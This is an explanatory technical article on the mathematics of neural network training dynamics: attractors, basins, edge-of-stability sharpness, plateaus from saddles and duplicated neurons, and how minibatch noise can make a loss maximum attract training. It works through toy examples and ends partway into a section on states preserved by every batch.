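# Attractors and Basins in Neural Network Training: What the Evidence Shows

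## What "attractor" and "basin" mean when a network is trained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Modern networks have millions or billions of them. Training changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit. Because the loss depends on every parameter, one can think of it as the height of a surface over a space with one axis per parameter. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape. A training run follows one path across that space.

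Neural network researchers have borrowed terms from dynamical systems, the study of rules applied over and over, to describe where training ends up. They say that networks settle into attractors, sit in basins or stall on plateaus. Some papers keep the exact meanings of these terms, and others use them much more loosely. People tend to confuse three claims, none of which implies the other two: that training cannot leave a state once it is there, that training moves toward the state from nearby, and that the state has low loss.

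### Training as a repeated map

The basic training method is gradient descent. Write θ for all the parameters together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss along every parameter axis. It points uphill, so gradient descent takes a step the other way:

θ_next = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The experimenter picks the step size η, also called the learning rate. Finding the slope on a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners nearly always use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope on a small random batch of examples at each step. With either method, the rule takes one parameter setting and returns the next, and training repeats the rule. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) describes SGD this way, as a dynamical system in discrete time. Theorists often work with gradient flow, an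 idealised version with infinitely small steps and no batch noise.

A loss with a single parameter is enough to show most of what follows:

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4

Its graph is W-shaped, with two minima at −1 and +1, where the loss is zero, and a hump of height 0.25 at 0. The slope is θ(θ² − 1). At θ = 0.5 the slope is −0.375, so with η = 0.1 the first step moves θ to 0.5375 and the second to about 0.576. The run gradually approaches +1. A run that starts at −0.5 gradually approaches −1.

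A fixed point is a setting that the update leaves unchanged. In this example, the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1. One step multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by 1 − ηc, called the multiplier, where c is the curvature of the loss at that point. The curvature here is 3θ² − 1, which is 2 at the minima (−1 and +1) and −1 at the hump (0). With η = 0.1, each step shrinks a small deviation from either minimum to 0.8 of its size, so the minima attract nearby settings. Each step enlarges a small deviation from 0 by a factor of 1.1, so 0 repels them.

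An attractor is a set of parameter values that training approaches from a sizeable set of starting points and then does not leave. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a given training procedure ends there. In the definition that Ly and Gong use, "sizeable" means that the basin has non-zero volume, so a random start has some chance of falling into it. The point 0 fails this condition because training ends there only if it starts at 0 or at one of a few isolated values that happen to lead to it.

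With small steps, the two basins are the negative and the positive numbers. Larger steps break this division, as Hofmann (2026) works out for the same loss in *The Map Behind the Flow*. With η = 0.5 and a start at 2, the slope is 6, so the first step is −3 and the run lands on −1, on the negative side. The division by sign holds only for starts with θ² below 1 + 1/η. If θ² is between 1 + 1/η and 1 + 2/η, the first step crosses zero, and the run may settle on the opposite side from where it started. If θ² is above 1 + 2/η, the jumps grow. For example, a run that starts at 3 with the same step size moves to −9 and then to 351.

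With two parameters, the loss can have a saddle, a point of zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Adding a term φ²/2 to the example, where φ is a second parameter, creates a saddle at θ = 0, φ = 0, where the loss falls along θ and rises along φ. A run that starts with θ exactly 0 has zero gradient in θ at every step, so it moves along the line θ = 0 to the saddle and stays there. The line is an invariant set, meaning that a run exactly on it never leaves it. A run that starts at θ = 0.001 drifts away from the line, slowly at first, and takes between 65 and 70 steps to reach θ = 0.5 when η = 0.1.

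### Why the step size decides what attracts

The multiplier at the two minima is 1 − 2η, and a deviation shrinks only if this is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 1. At η = 1.1 the multiplier is −1.2, so each step near the minimum overshoots it by more than the last. But according to Hofmann's analysis, the run settles into alternating between two values, about 0.81 and 1.12, on either side of the minimum. This two-point cycle attracts nearby runs for η between 1 and about 1.236. Larger steps on the same loss function produce cycles of four, eight and more points, then chaotic wandering from about η = 1.302, and past η = 2 runs generally diverge.

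| State | Does training stay once exactly there? | Does it approach from nearby? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = +1, η = 0.1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| θ = +1, η = 1.1 | yes | no | 0 |
| cycle 0.81 ↔ 1.12, η = 1.1 | yes | yes | 0.015 to 0.028 |
| θ = 0, any η | yes | no | 0.25 |
| all θ from 0.95 to 1.05, η = 1.1 | no | no | below 0.003 |

Whether a minimum is an attractor therefore depends on both the loss landscape and the optimiser, including its step size.

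The same condition carries over to many parameters, where the curvature differs by direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Near a minimum the loss is close to quadratic, and deviations along each eigenvector evolve separately, each with its own multiplier. Gradient descent is stable there only if the sharpness is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With a step size of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and the run converges. With a step size of 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and the run diverges, although it still converges in the flatter direction. Momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, raises the limit to (2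 + 2β)/η in its standard form. At η = 0.01, a minimum of sharpness 300 is therefore unstable under plain gradient descent, whose limit is 200, but stable under momentum with β = 0.9, whose limit is 380.

Real networks reach this limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained with gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run. In one experiment, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at iteration 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit. The cut did not change the network's weights or the loss landscape, so the optimiser had been holding the sharpness down.

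It took longer to explain why training does not diverge. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a negative feedback in which the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction once the sharpness passes 2/η, and the oscillation lowers the curvature in that direction until it is back under the limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that under SGD the loss landscape changes from step to step, because each step uses a different sample. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) report SGD experiments in which the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η. The ordinary sharpness settles lower, and lower still for small batches. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) collects several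 versions of the condition for different optimisers and batch regimes.

At the edge of stability, the loss is still falling and the parameters are still moving. Only the sharpness at their current position holds steady, so the edge is not an attractor in the sense of a point where training comes to rest.

### Things that go by the name of basin

Much of the literature uses "basin" for something other than a set of starting points. Often it means a low-loss region, a connected part of parameter space in which the loss stays under some level. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, report the view that distant minima belong to one basin if a flat region connects them. (Their own measurements use the word more loosely again, for stretches in which a walk down the gradient stops making progress. "Plateau" is the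 better word for those.)

In the one-parameter example, a single low-loss region can extend across both basins of attraction if the loss threshold is high enough. Below a loss of 0.01 there are two separate regions, and the one on the right runs from about 0.89 to 1.10. Below 0.3 there is one region, because the hump between the basins is only 0.25 high.

The disagreement can also run the other way, with part of a connected low-loss region attracting and part of it repelling. Hofmann's two-factor model shows this with about the smallest possible two-layer network, in which one weight x feeds another weight y and the loss is (xy − 1)²/2. (If x and y start equal, they stay equal, and the update is the same as in the one-parameter example.) Every point with xy = 1 has zero loss, so the minima form a continuous curve. The sharpness along it is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½).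 With a step size of 0.6, the sharpness limit is 3.33, so gradient descent can come to rest at (1, 1), but a small disturbance at (2, ½) grows, even though a continuous path of zero loss connects the two points. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) similarly proves, for its own model problem, that minima too sharp for the step size still have basins, but that these have zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of landing in one.

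"Basin" can also mean a region where a network's scores hold steady under disturbance. In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) add random noise to a training example and define the size of its "attraction basin" as the noise level at which accuracy falls to 50%. They define a similar measure for noise in the weights. These are useful measures of robustness, but the network isn't trained after the disturbance, so they don't show whether training would bring it back. The loss can also change while scores hold steady. If a benchmark for the one-parameter example checked only whether θ is positive, every positive θ would get a perfect score, including values where the loss is very large.

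A network's activity can also have attractors, but these are in the space of neuron states, whereas the attractors of training are in the space of parameters. A Hopfield network, for example, is a set of interconnected neurons whose activity evolves until it settles, and the patterns it settles on are its memories. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, follow such attractors in a network of 81 neurons. To map the memories at a given stage of learning, they hold the weights fixed and let the activity run. The weights shape the attractors, so memories appear and vanish as learning changes the weights. Other recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, can have such attractors too.

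For low-loss regions there is a standard measurement, the loss barrier. Take two trained networks with parameters θ_A and θ_B, mix them in proportion α, and look for the largest rise of the loss above the straight-line mixture of the two endpoint losses:

barrier(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }

In the one-parameter example, the barrier between −1 and +1 is 0.25, the height of the hump. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity when two networks have no notable barrier between them. A barrier is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because it describes the loss only along the straight line between the networks. In the two-factor model, the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.16, so there is a barrier between them, but the curve xy = 1 connects them at zero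 loss throughout. The presence or absence of a barrier also doesn't show where training would go from any point on the line.

### Two identical neurons

Larger networks contain many invariant sets, and the simplest comes from two neurons with the same weights. Suppose a network has two neurons in its hidden layer, with incoming weights w₁ and w₂, outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, and output v₁σ(w₁x) + v₂σ(w₂x), where σ is the activation function and x the input. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient for w₁ is e·v₁·σ′(w₁x)·x and the gradient for v₁ is e·σ(w₁x). The formulas for the second neuron are the same with the index changed. If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, both neurons get the same update, so they stay equal after every step. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Stochastic Collapse* for any two neurons in the same layer of a feed-forward network,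 whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate.

Such cloned units can never separate during training. This alone doesn't affect an ordinary run, because random initial weights are never exactly equal. An ordinary run is affected if training makes nearly equal neurons more alike. Whether it does depends on the average factor by which a step changes the gap between two such neurons, and the symmetry argument doesn't determine that factor.

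Ly and Gong measured it in a network of this design, with two tanh neurons trained by full-batch gradient descent on eight random data points. At a learning rate of 2.7, the gap shrank on average, by roughly 2% per step in the slower of the two directions that lead away from equality, so the state with identical neurons does attract here. But the gap in that direction grew in nearly 29% of 32-step stretches, and as a result the basin has no clean edge. Starting points that lead to identical neurons lie arbitrarily close to ones that lead to neurons of opposite sign or to divergence. Knowing the starting point almost four orders of magnitude more precisely only halves the chance of predicting the wrong outcome. This is a toy network trained with a very large step size. In gentler settings the basin is probably closer to a neat region around the attractor, although the definition of an attractor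 doesn't require that.

### What "self-reinforcing" has to mean

Accounts of training often describe a pattern as self-reinforcing. This claim is testable only if it means that the pattern changes later updates in ways that make the pattern grow or persist. The natural test is to remove or weaken the pattern in one of two copies of a network, then train both on the same batches. If the updates are the same, the pattern lasts for some other reason.

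Near the hump of the one-parameter example, a displacement from 0 reinforces itself, since the step away from 0 is twice as large at θ = 0.02 as at θ = 0.01. A position on the floor of the two-factor valley does not reinforce itself. A network at (1, 1) stays there, but if someone moves it along the curve to another point with xy = 1, it stays there too, because the gradient is zero at both points. Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop, though many informal claims rely only on it.

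The length of the test can also change the result. When the sharpness in a full-batch run first crosses 2/η, the oscillation along the sharpest direction reinforces itself. In one of the 2021 experiments, it grew for about 200 steps before the loss spiked, and then it reduced the curvature that had been driving it. Anyone who ended the comparison within those 200 steps would have seen the reinforcement but missed that the loop limits itself.

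## Models that can be solved: why training stalls on plateaus

Loss curves often have plateaus, stretches of training where the loss hardly changes, followed by rapid improvement. The curve alone is not enough to tell whether a run on a plateau has settled for good or is about to speed up. Theorists have therefore studied models small enough to solve the equations of training, or at least to find where the gradient is zero. In most of these models, a run on a plateau is slowly leaving a saddle, but in a few it has reached an attractor where the loss is higher than the lowest the network could achieve.

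### Growth in proportion to size

The two-factor model from the previous section, in which one weight x feeds another weight y, already has a plateau. Replace its target of 1 with a general target a, so that the loss is (xy − a)²/2. Under gradient flow, the weights change at these rates:

dx/dt = y(a − xy)

dy/dt = x(a − xy)

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. If both start small and equal, they stay equal, and their product s = xy obeys

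ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

While s is far below the target a, a − s is nearly constant, so s grows at a rate proportional to its current size, which makes the growth self-reinforcing.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived this equation for networks that have several layers but no activation functions. Such a network can only multiply its input by a matrix, whatever its depth. Its training is nonlinear all the same, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns, and the singular value of each pattern is its target strength a. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the patterns, each pattern follows the equation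 above on its own. The time it takes to grow from s₀ to s is

t = (1/2a) · ln[ s(a − s₀) / (s₀(a − s)) ]

Suppose that every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001. A pattern with a = 1 reaches half its final strength at t = 3.45, and one with a = 0.2 at t = 13.2. A network learning both starts with a loss of about 0.52. The loss falls to 0.02 by t = 5, then by less than 0.01 over the next five units of time. The weaker pattern keeps growing throughout this plateau, but it is still too small to make much difference to the loss. A starting strength ten times smaller would delay the stronger pattern by 1.15 and the weaker one by about 5.8.

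A single weight w with loss (w − a)²/2 has no such delay, because its speed is a − w, which is largest at the start. The two-layer network has a plateau because each layer scales the other's gradient. Adding layers strengthens this feedback. With three weight matrices in a row, the early growth rate is proportional to s^(4/3), and the exponent approaches 2 as the number of layers increases.

The pattern here clearly passes the previous section's test for self-reinforcement. If one of two copies starts at 0.0005 instead of 0.001, its pattern at first grows half as fast, and it reaches half strength at t = 3.80 instead of 3.45. Both copies still converge to the same value, so a pattern can reinforce itself strongly without leaving any lasting difference between runs.

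The point x = y = 0 is a saddle: the loss falls along the line x = y and rises along x = −y. Training converges to it only if x starts exactly equal to −y. Saxe and colleagues draw on an older result that the loss landscape of a linear network has saddles but no local minima other than global ones. Plateaus in training a linear network are therefore temporary, except from a negligible set of starting points.

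Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with 32 neurons that use tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around zero, on data with a tree-like structure. The patterns in this network grew along much the same curves as those in the linear network, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. The two networks are most likely to behave alike early in training, while the weights are small enough for tanh to act almost like a linear function.

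### Copying a neuron

Nonlinear networks can have plateaus that never end. *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 2000) describes one way they arise.

A point where a small network's gradient is zero becomes a straight line of zero-gradient points in a network with one more hidden neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron in the small network has incoming weights w and outgoing weight v. The larger network replaces it with two neurons that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights γv and (1 − γ)v. These outgoing weights add up to v, so both networks compute the same function. For each copy, the gradient of the outgoing weight is the same as in the small network, and the gradient of the incoming weights is the old one multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. Both old gradients were zero, so the new ones are too. This works for any γ, including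 negative values and values above 1. At γ = ½ the two neurons are cloned units. Elsewhere on the line their outgoing weights differ, but training still does not move them.

Whether the line attracts training depends on what happens to the loss when the two copies drift apart. Move the incoming weights of one copy by (1 − γ)d and those of the other by −γd, where d is a small vector. To first order, the effects on the output cancel. What remains is a second-order change in the loss:

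½ γ(1 − γ) dᵀHd, with H = v Σₖ eₖ σ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples xₖ, and eₖ is the network's remaining error on each. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) call H the inner Hessian in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when γ is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range, so the sign of the whole expression depends on both γ and H.

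Fukumizu and Amari already had a condition of this kind for two copies. Ding and colleagues prove a fuller classification for any number of copies, in two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, a single output and squared error. For two copies of a neuron at a local minimum of the small network with nonzero loss, it comes to this:

| Inner Hessian H | 0 < γ < 1 | γ < 0 or γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
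| positive in every direction | local minima | saddles |
| negative in every direction | saddles | local minima |
| positive in some directions, negative in others | saddles | saddles |

With three copies, shares of 1, 1 and −1 always give a saddle unless H is exactly zero. If the small network was at a saddle to begin with, copying a neuron produces only saddles. Frozen units are an exception in the other direction. If a neuron's output does not respond to small changes in its incoming weights, copying it at a local minimum gives local minima along the entire line. (Ding and colleagues call such a set of points a "stationary plateau", which is a place in parameter space and not a stretch of training.)

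Attracting parts of the line draw in nearby runs and keep them there, at a loss no lower than that of the smaller network. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often this happens. They trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a regression task with two inputs, following gradient flow until it converged. The neurons had no biases (constant terms that shift a neuron's input). Between 10% and 30% of the random starts ended with duplicated neurons. Networks of different sizes often stopped at exactly the same loss because they computed the same function. In one case they examined closely, small disturbances died out for γ between 0 and 1. Outside that range, disturbed runs left the line and ended in other minima.

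When Martinelli and colleagues added biases, almost all the attracting parts disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to H, which then needs the same sign in one more direction. This probably explains some of the drop, but may not explain all of it. Earlier theoretical work had predicted a similar effect for networks with several outputs or several layers. Practical networks usually have at least one of these features, so probably few of their plateaus come from runs settling on a line of duplicated neurons.

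### Channels that look like minima

In the experiments with biases, Martinelli and colleagues found another kind of flat region, a channel that runs roughly parallel to a line of duplicated neurons. As training moves along the channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

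As the opposite weights on two nearly identical neurons grow, they amplify the small difference between the neurons, much as dividing by a small step does in the definition of a derivative. In the limit, the pair computes an ordinary neuron plus a term that a single neuron cannot produce, (u·x)σ′(w·x), where u is another vector of weights.

In one example, a neuron was duplicated in a trained network with three hidden neurons, and the resulting four-neuron network was pushed off the line at γ = 1.5. Pushing it in one direction led to an ordinary minimum, while pushing it in the opposite direction led into a channel, where γ kept increasing. Runs from standard random starting weights also reached channels with substantial probability on every dataset in the study, and more often when the target function was rough. This also happened in networks with up to three hidden layers. Losses in the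 channels were similar to those at ordinary minima.

A run in a channel keeps moving, so no finite setting of the weights there is an attractor, but without a close look at the weights it is easy to mistake for a run that has settled in a flat minimum. The channels are flat only along their length. In the directions across a channel, sharpness was higher than at ordinary minima and kept rising. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds 2/η, so it should not be able to follow a channel indefinitely, whereas gradient flow has no such limit.

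### From saddle to saddle

A wide network contains zero-gradient points from many narrower ones, so a training run may pass several saddles in a row, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account for layers that add up the outputs of similar units. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in a transformer, the usual design for language models).

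Fukumizu and Amari had found that a zero-gradient point is preserved not only by copying a neuron but also by adding a unit with zero weights, provided that such a unit has zero output. Zhang and colleagues add two more cases. A scaled copy of an existing unit preserves the point if scaling the unit's incoming weights scales its output by the same factor. This holds for positive factors with ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In linear networks, the new unit can also be a weighted combination of several existing ones. The same relations define invariant sets. Under gradient flow, zero units stay at zero, proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and cloned units stay equal. On such a set, a wide network can compute only what a narrower one could. A path within the set of networks with two effective units can lead from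 a one-unit saddle to a two-unit saddle.

Zhang and colleagues also prove these facts for deep networks, but the proofs show only that the paths exist. To find out whether training follows them, they analyse two-layer networks with small initial weights and find two mechanisms.

In linear networks, the differences come from the data. All neurons first grow along the strongest pattern. If the initial weights have size ε and the two strongest patterns have strengths a₁ and a₂, then when the weights along the first pattern reach order 1, those along the second have order ε^(1 − a₂/a₁). With strengths of 1 and 0.2 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.004. The network is then very close to one with a single effective unit, and it approaches the corresponding saddle.

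Attention heads without the usual softmax step (which turns scores into proportions) behave differently, because each head's contribution depends on the square of its key and query weights, which determine which inputs it draws on. Here the differences between heads come from their initial weights. The growth of a unit resembles dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0099. Growth proportional to size would preserve the ratio between them, so the second unit would still be half as large as the first. For a small initial advantage to make one unit much larger than the others, growth has to be faster than proportional.

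The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, whereas adding neurons hardly affected those of linear networks. When the researchers made all patterns equally strong, linear networks lost every plateau except the first, but linear attention's plateaus only became shorter. These results are better evidence for the mechanisms than a match between two loss curves would be, because the two kinds of network responded differently to the same change, as predicted.

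Beyond the first transition, the proof has gaps and is partly heuristic. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They also identify cases where the account fails. In a two-layer tanh network with small initial weights, the neurons' weights become proportional early in training, just as in a linear network. But tanh does not preserve this proportionality, so nothing guides training to the next saddle, and they conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Large random initial weights also usually prevent these dynamics, because training then starts far from the invariant sets.

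### How long the first plateau lasts

More is known about the first escape than about the ones that follow. Suppose that r layers of a network start with small weights of size ε, while the others start at ordinary size. The gradient of each small layer contains the product of the other r − 1 small layers, so their weights grow roughly as dw/dt = Γw^(r−1). Here Γ measures the correlation between the inputs and the target. Integrating this gives the escape time, apart from constant factors:

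- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of 3 or more

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove this law for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, trained by gradient flow. The linear model of Saxe and colleagues, with its logarithmic delay, is the case r = 2. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the escape time by about 1.5 for r = 2, by 10 for r = 3 and by 100 for r = 4. Layers that start at ordinary size affect only the constant factors, so a very deep network can have a short first plateau if few of its layers start small.

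The proof was difficult because linear networks conserve the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers, but smooth nonlinear networks do not. Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for this discrepancy and show that it stays small while the weights are small. Their theory requires Γ to be above zero, so it does not cover targets that have no linear correlation with the input, such as x² when the inputs are symmetric around zero.

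They also find that a network can learn several features of a target at once. When a network with a single output leaves the first saddle, it learns the features together, in proportions set by the target and the input data. A steep drop in loss after the first plateau therefore does not show that the network has just learned one particular feature.

For ReLU and similar activation functions, other proofs cover parts of the sequence. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that along the optimal direction of escape from the origin, one pattern dominates the weight matrix more strongly in deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, or at least twice as large in layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that deep ReLU networks then visit a series of saddles.

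*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) covers later saddles, where some neurons are already active and the rest have zero weights. Kumar and Haupt prove that a run starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle on a direction. In experiments, the runs then moved close to another saddle of the same kind, but they have not proved this step. They describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

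### A two-neuron model with noisy data

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, follow a very small network to the end of training on noisy data. It has one input, two tanh neurons and no biases:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

Maleknia and Sato trained a network to fit 2 tanh(x), a target for which one neuron would be enough. They drew 100 data points, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ran gradient descent for two million steps. The network first slowed down near settings where it acts like a smaller network. It then stayed for a while near settings that reproduce the target, and finally moved to one that also fits the noise. They call this route the "saddle-saddle-attractor scenario".

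They prove that, with noisy data, the gradient is almost surely nonzero at every setting that reproduces the target exactly, so training cannot come to rest there. They also prove that, with a small enough step size, a run either converges to a zero-gradient point or its weights grow without bound. Their uniqueness theorem says that if the network has no more parameters than data points, the weights stay bounded and the noise is small enough, then with high probability only one setting reaches the lowest training loss, not counting equivalent settings that differ by swapping neurons or flipping the signs of both weights of one neuron. The route past two saddles is a conjecture, which they support with numerical runs.

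The condition on the number of parameters excludes overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than data points. Uniqueness can fail completely in those networks. For example, the two-factor model has two parameters and in effect one data point, and it reaches its lowest loss at every point on the curve xy = a. The theorem also assumes bounded weights, so it doesn't cover runs that enter a channel to infinity.

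Even where the theorem applies, training may not end at the unique lowest point. Maleknia and Sato state that almost every start leads there, but the classification by Ding and colleagues casts doubt on this. In a network with one input and no biases, the inner Hessian is a single number. Unless this number happens to be zero, part of the line formed by duplicating the best one-neuron fit consists of local minima. With noisy data, that line passes close to the settings that reproduce the target. This line is probably the "saddle" near which the runs linger, and training from some starts should end there for good. All of Maleknia and Sato's runs reached the same solution, so such starts may be uncommon in their set-up. However, Martinelli and colleagues found such starts in 10% to 30% of cases in a different set-up, also without biases.

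### From small models to large networks

In these models, a long plateau can occur without any local minimum. A product of small weights is enough to cause one, and its length then depends on the data and the initial weights. Experimenters could test this in a large network by rescaling the initial weights of a few layers, or changing how strongly the inputs correlate with the target, and seeing whether the plateau lengthens or shortens as the theory predicts.

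The shape of a loss curve is much weaker evidence, since slow growth from a saddle, a channel to infinity and an attracting line of duplicated neurons can all produce a flat curve. A plateau also doesn't show that a large network is behaving like a smaller one. That inference would need a complete list of the zero-gradient points that training can approach, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether theirs is complete. The proofs mostly assume small initial weights and gradient flow, and none includes the noise from random batches.

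Rawal and DeWeese point out that a run can also exhaust its computing budget before it leaves a saddle, and the final network then lacks whatever has not yet emerged. With three or more small layers, the escape time grows so quickly as the initial weights shrink that a temporary plateau can easily outlast the budget.

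## Models with batch noise: how training can settle away from a minimum

The models in the previous section leave out the noise from random batches. At many saddles in a neural network, every batch has zero gradient in the directions that lead away, so at the saddle this noise doesn't push the run off and shorten the plateau. Near such a point, batch noise can turn a state that repels gradient flow into an attractor.

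### Multiplying by a random number

In the one-parameter example from the first section, with loss (θ² − 1)²/4 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies a small θ by 1.1, so the run moves away from the hump at 0. Now suppose the loss differs between batches but, like the average loss, is always symmetric around 0. Each batch's loss then has zero slope at 0, and close to 0 its slope is proportional to θ. If half the batches have curvature 4 at 0 and the other half have −6, the average is still −1, and each step near 0 multiplies θ by 0.6 or 1.6 with equal probability.

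The average multiplier is still 1.1. But 0.6 × 1.6 is 0.96, so a run that meets one batch of each kind ends up slightly closer to 0. After 50 of each, its displacement is 13% of what it was, and a typical run eventually goes to 0. If the same multipliers applied at any distance, the average displacement over all possible runs would grow about 13,800-fold over the same 100 batches, because a few runs with unusually many 1.6s make up nearly all of that average.

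This is easier to see with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 1.6 adds 0.47 to ln θ, while a factor of 0.6 subtracts 0.51. When random multipliers are symmetric around their average, those below it are always further from it on the log scale than the matching ones above it.

Chen and colleagues solve a continuous version of this example:

dθ = (θ − θ³)dt + ζθ dB

Here dB is the increment of a continuous random walk and ζ sets the noise level. Over a short time h, this equation multiplies θ by 1 + u, where u has mean (1 − θ²)h and variance ζ²h. Since ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2, the average rate of change of ln θ is

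1 − θ² − ζ²/2

The last term comes entirely from the noise and is always negative. If ζ is above √2, the whole expression is negative at every θ, so ln θ falls without limit and θ approaches 0 from any starting point. The hump at θ = 0, where the loss is 0.25, is then the attractor, and no run stays at either minimum.

Below that threshold the change is gradual, and the long-run probability density of θ is proportional to |θ|^(2/ζ² − 2) · e^(−θ²/ζ²). (The formula printed in the paper has an error in the exponent, but the threshold stated there is correct.) For ζ below 1, the density peaks at ±√(1 − ζ²), closer to 0 than the minima are. For ζ between 1 and √2, the peak is at 0, though runs repeatedly move away from it and return. Chen and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations with minima at ±√1.5, where the predicted threshold is √3. They ran 10,000 trajectories at each of 50 noise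 levels, and the share of runs that ended at 0 rose suddenly at the predicted level.

### The noise term and the condition for attraction

To treat other losses in the same way, Chen and colleagues approximate SGD by gradient flow plus random noise. The strength of the noise at each θ is

D(θ) = (η/2b) · Var(θ)

where b is the batch size and Var(θ) the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. Suppose that no batch ever moves a run away from θ = 0. Then D is zero there, and because a variance cannot be negative, its slope is zero too. Near 0, both the gradient and the typical size of the noise are proportional to θ. Chen and colleagues prove that, if D″(0) is positive, the point attracts when

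L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not attract when the sum is negative. At a minimum the first term is positive, so noise of this kind only strengthens the attraction. At a maximum the first term is negative, and the noise has to outweigh it.

In the example with two kinds of batch, treating each batch as a single example gives D = 1.25θ², so the sum is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and the hump attracts. Halving the step size halves D, which makes the sum −0.375, so the hump repels again. The exact calculation gives the same result, since the multipliers become 0.8 and 1.3 and their product is 1.04, which is above 1. Whether the hump attracts depends on the ratio η/b as well as on the loss.

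"Attracts" has a probabilistic meaning here. For any distance and any small probability of failure, training that starts close enough to the point must stay within that distance forever, except with at most that probability. An unlucky series of batches early on can still make a run that starts near the point escape.

For models with several parameters, Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. The difficulty is that noise along the line back to the invariant set helps pull a run in, as in one dimension, but noise in the other directions perpendicular to the set pushes it out. A run may therefore meet the condition in some directions but not in others.

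In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), Ziyin, Li and colleagues had already constructed problems in which SGD converges to a local maximum, takes arbitrarily long to escape a saddle, or tends to settle in a sharp minimum rather than a flat one. They also built one in which AMSGrad, an optimiser that adapts its step size to past gradients, converges to a maximum. They analysed SGD's discrete updates, so their results do not depend on a continuous approximation. However, these are worst cases, mostly with a single parameter, designed to show what is possible. They do not establish how often anything similar happens in an ordinary network.

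### Two states that every batch preserves

Ordinary networks have many states that no batch can move them out of. Chen and colleagues derive two kinds from the network's symmetries.

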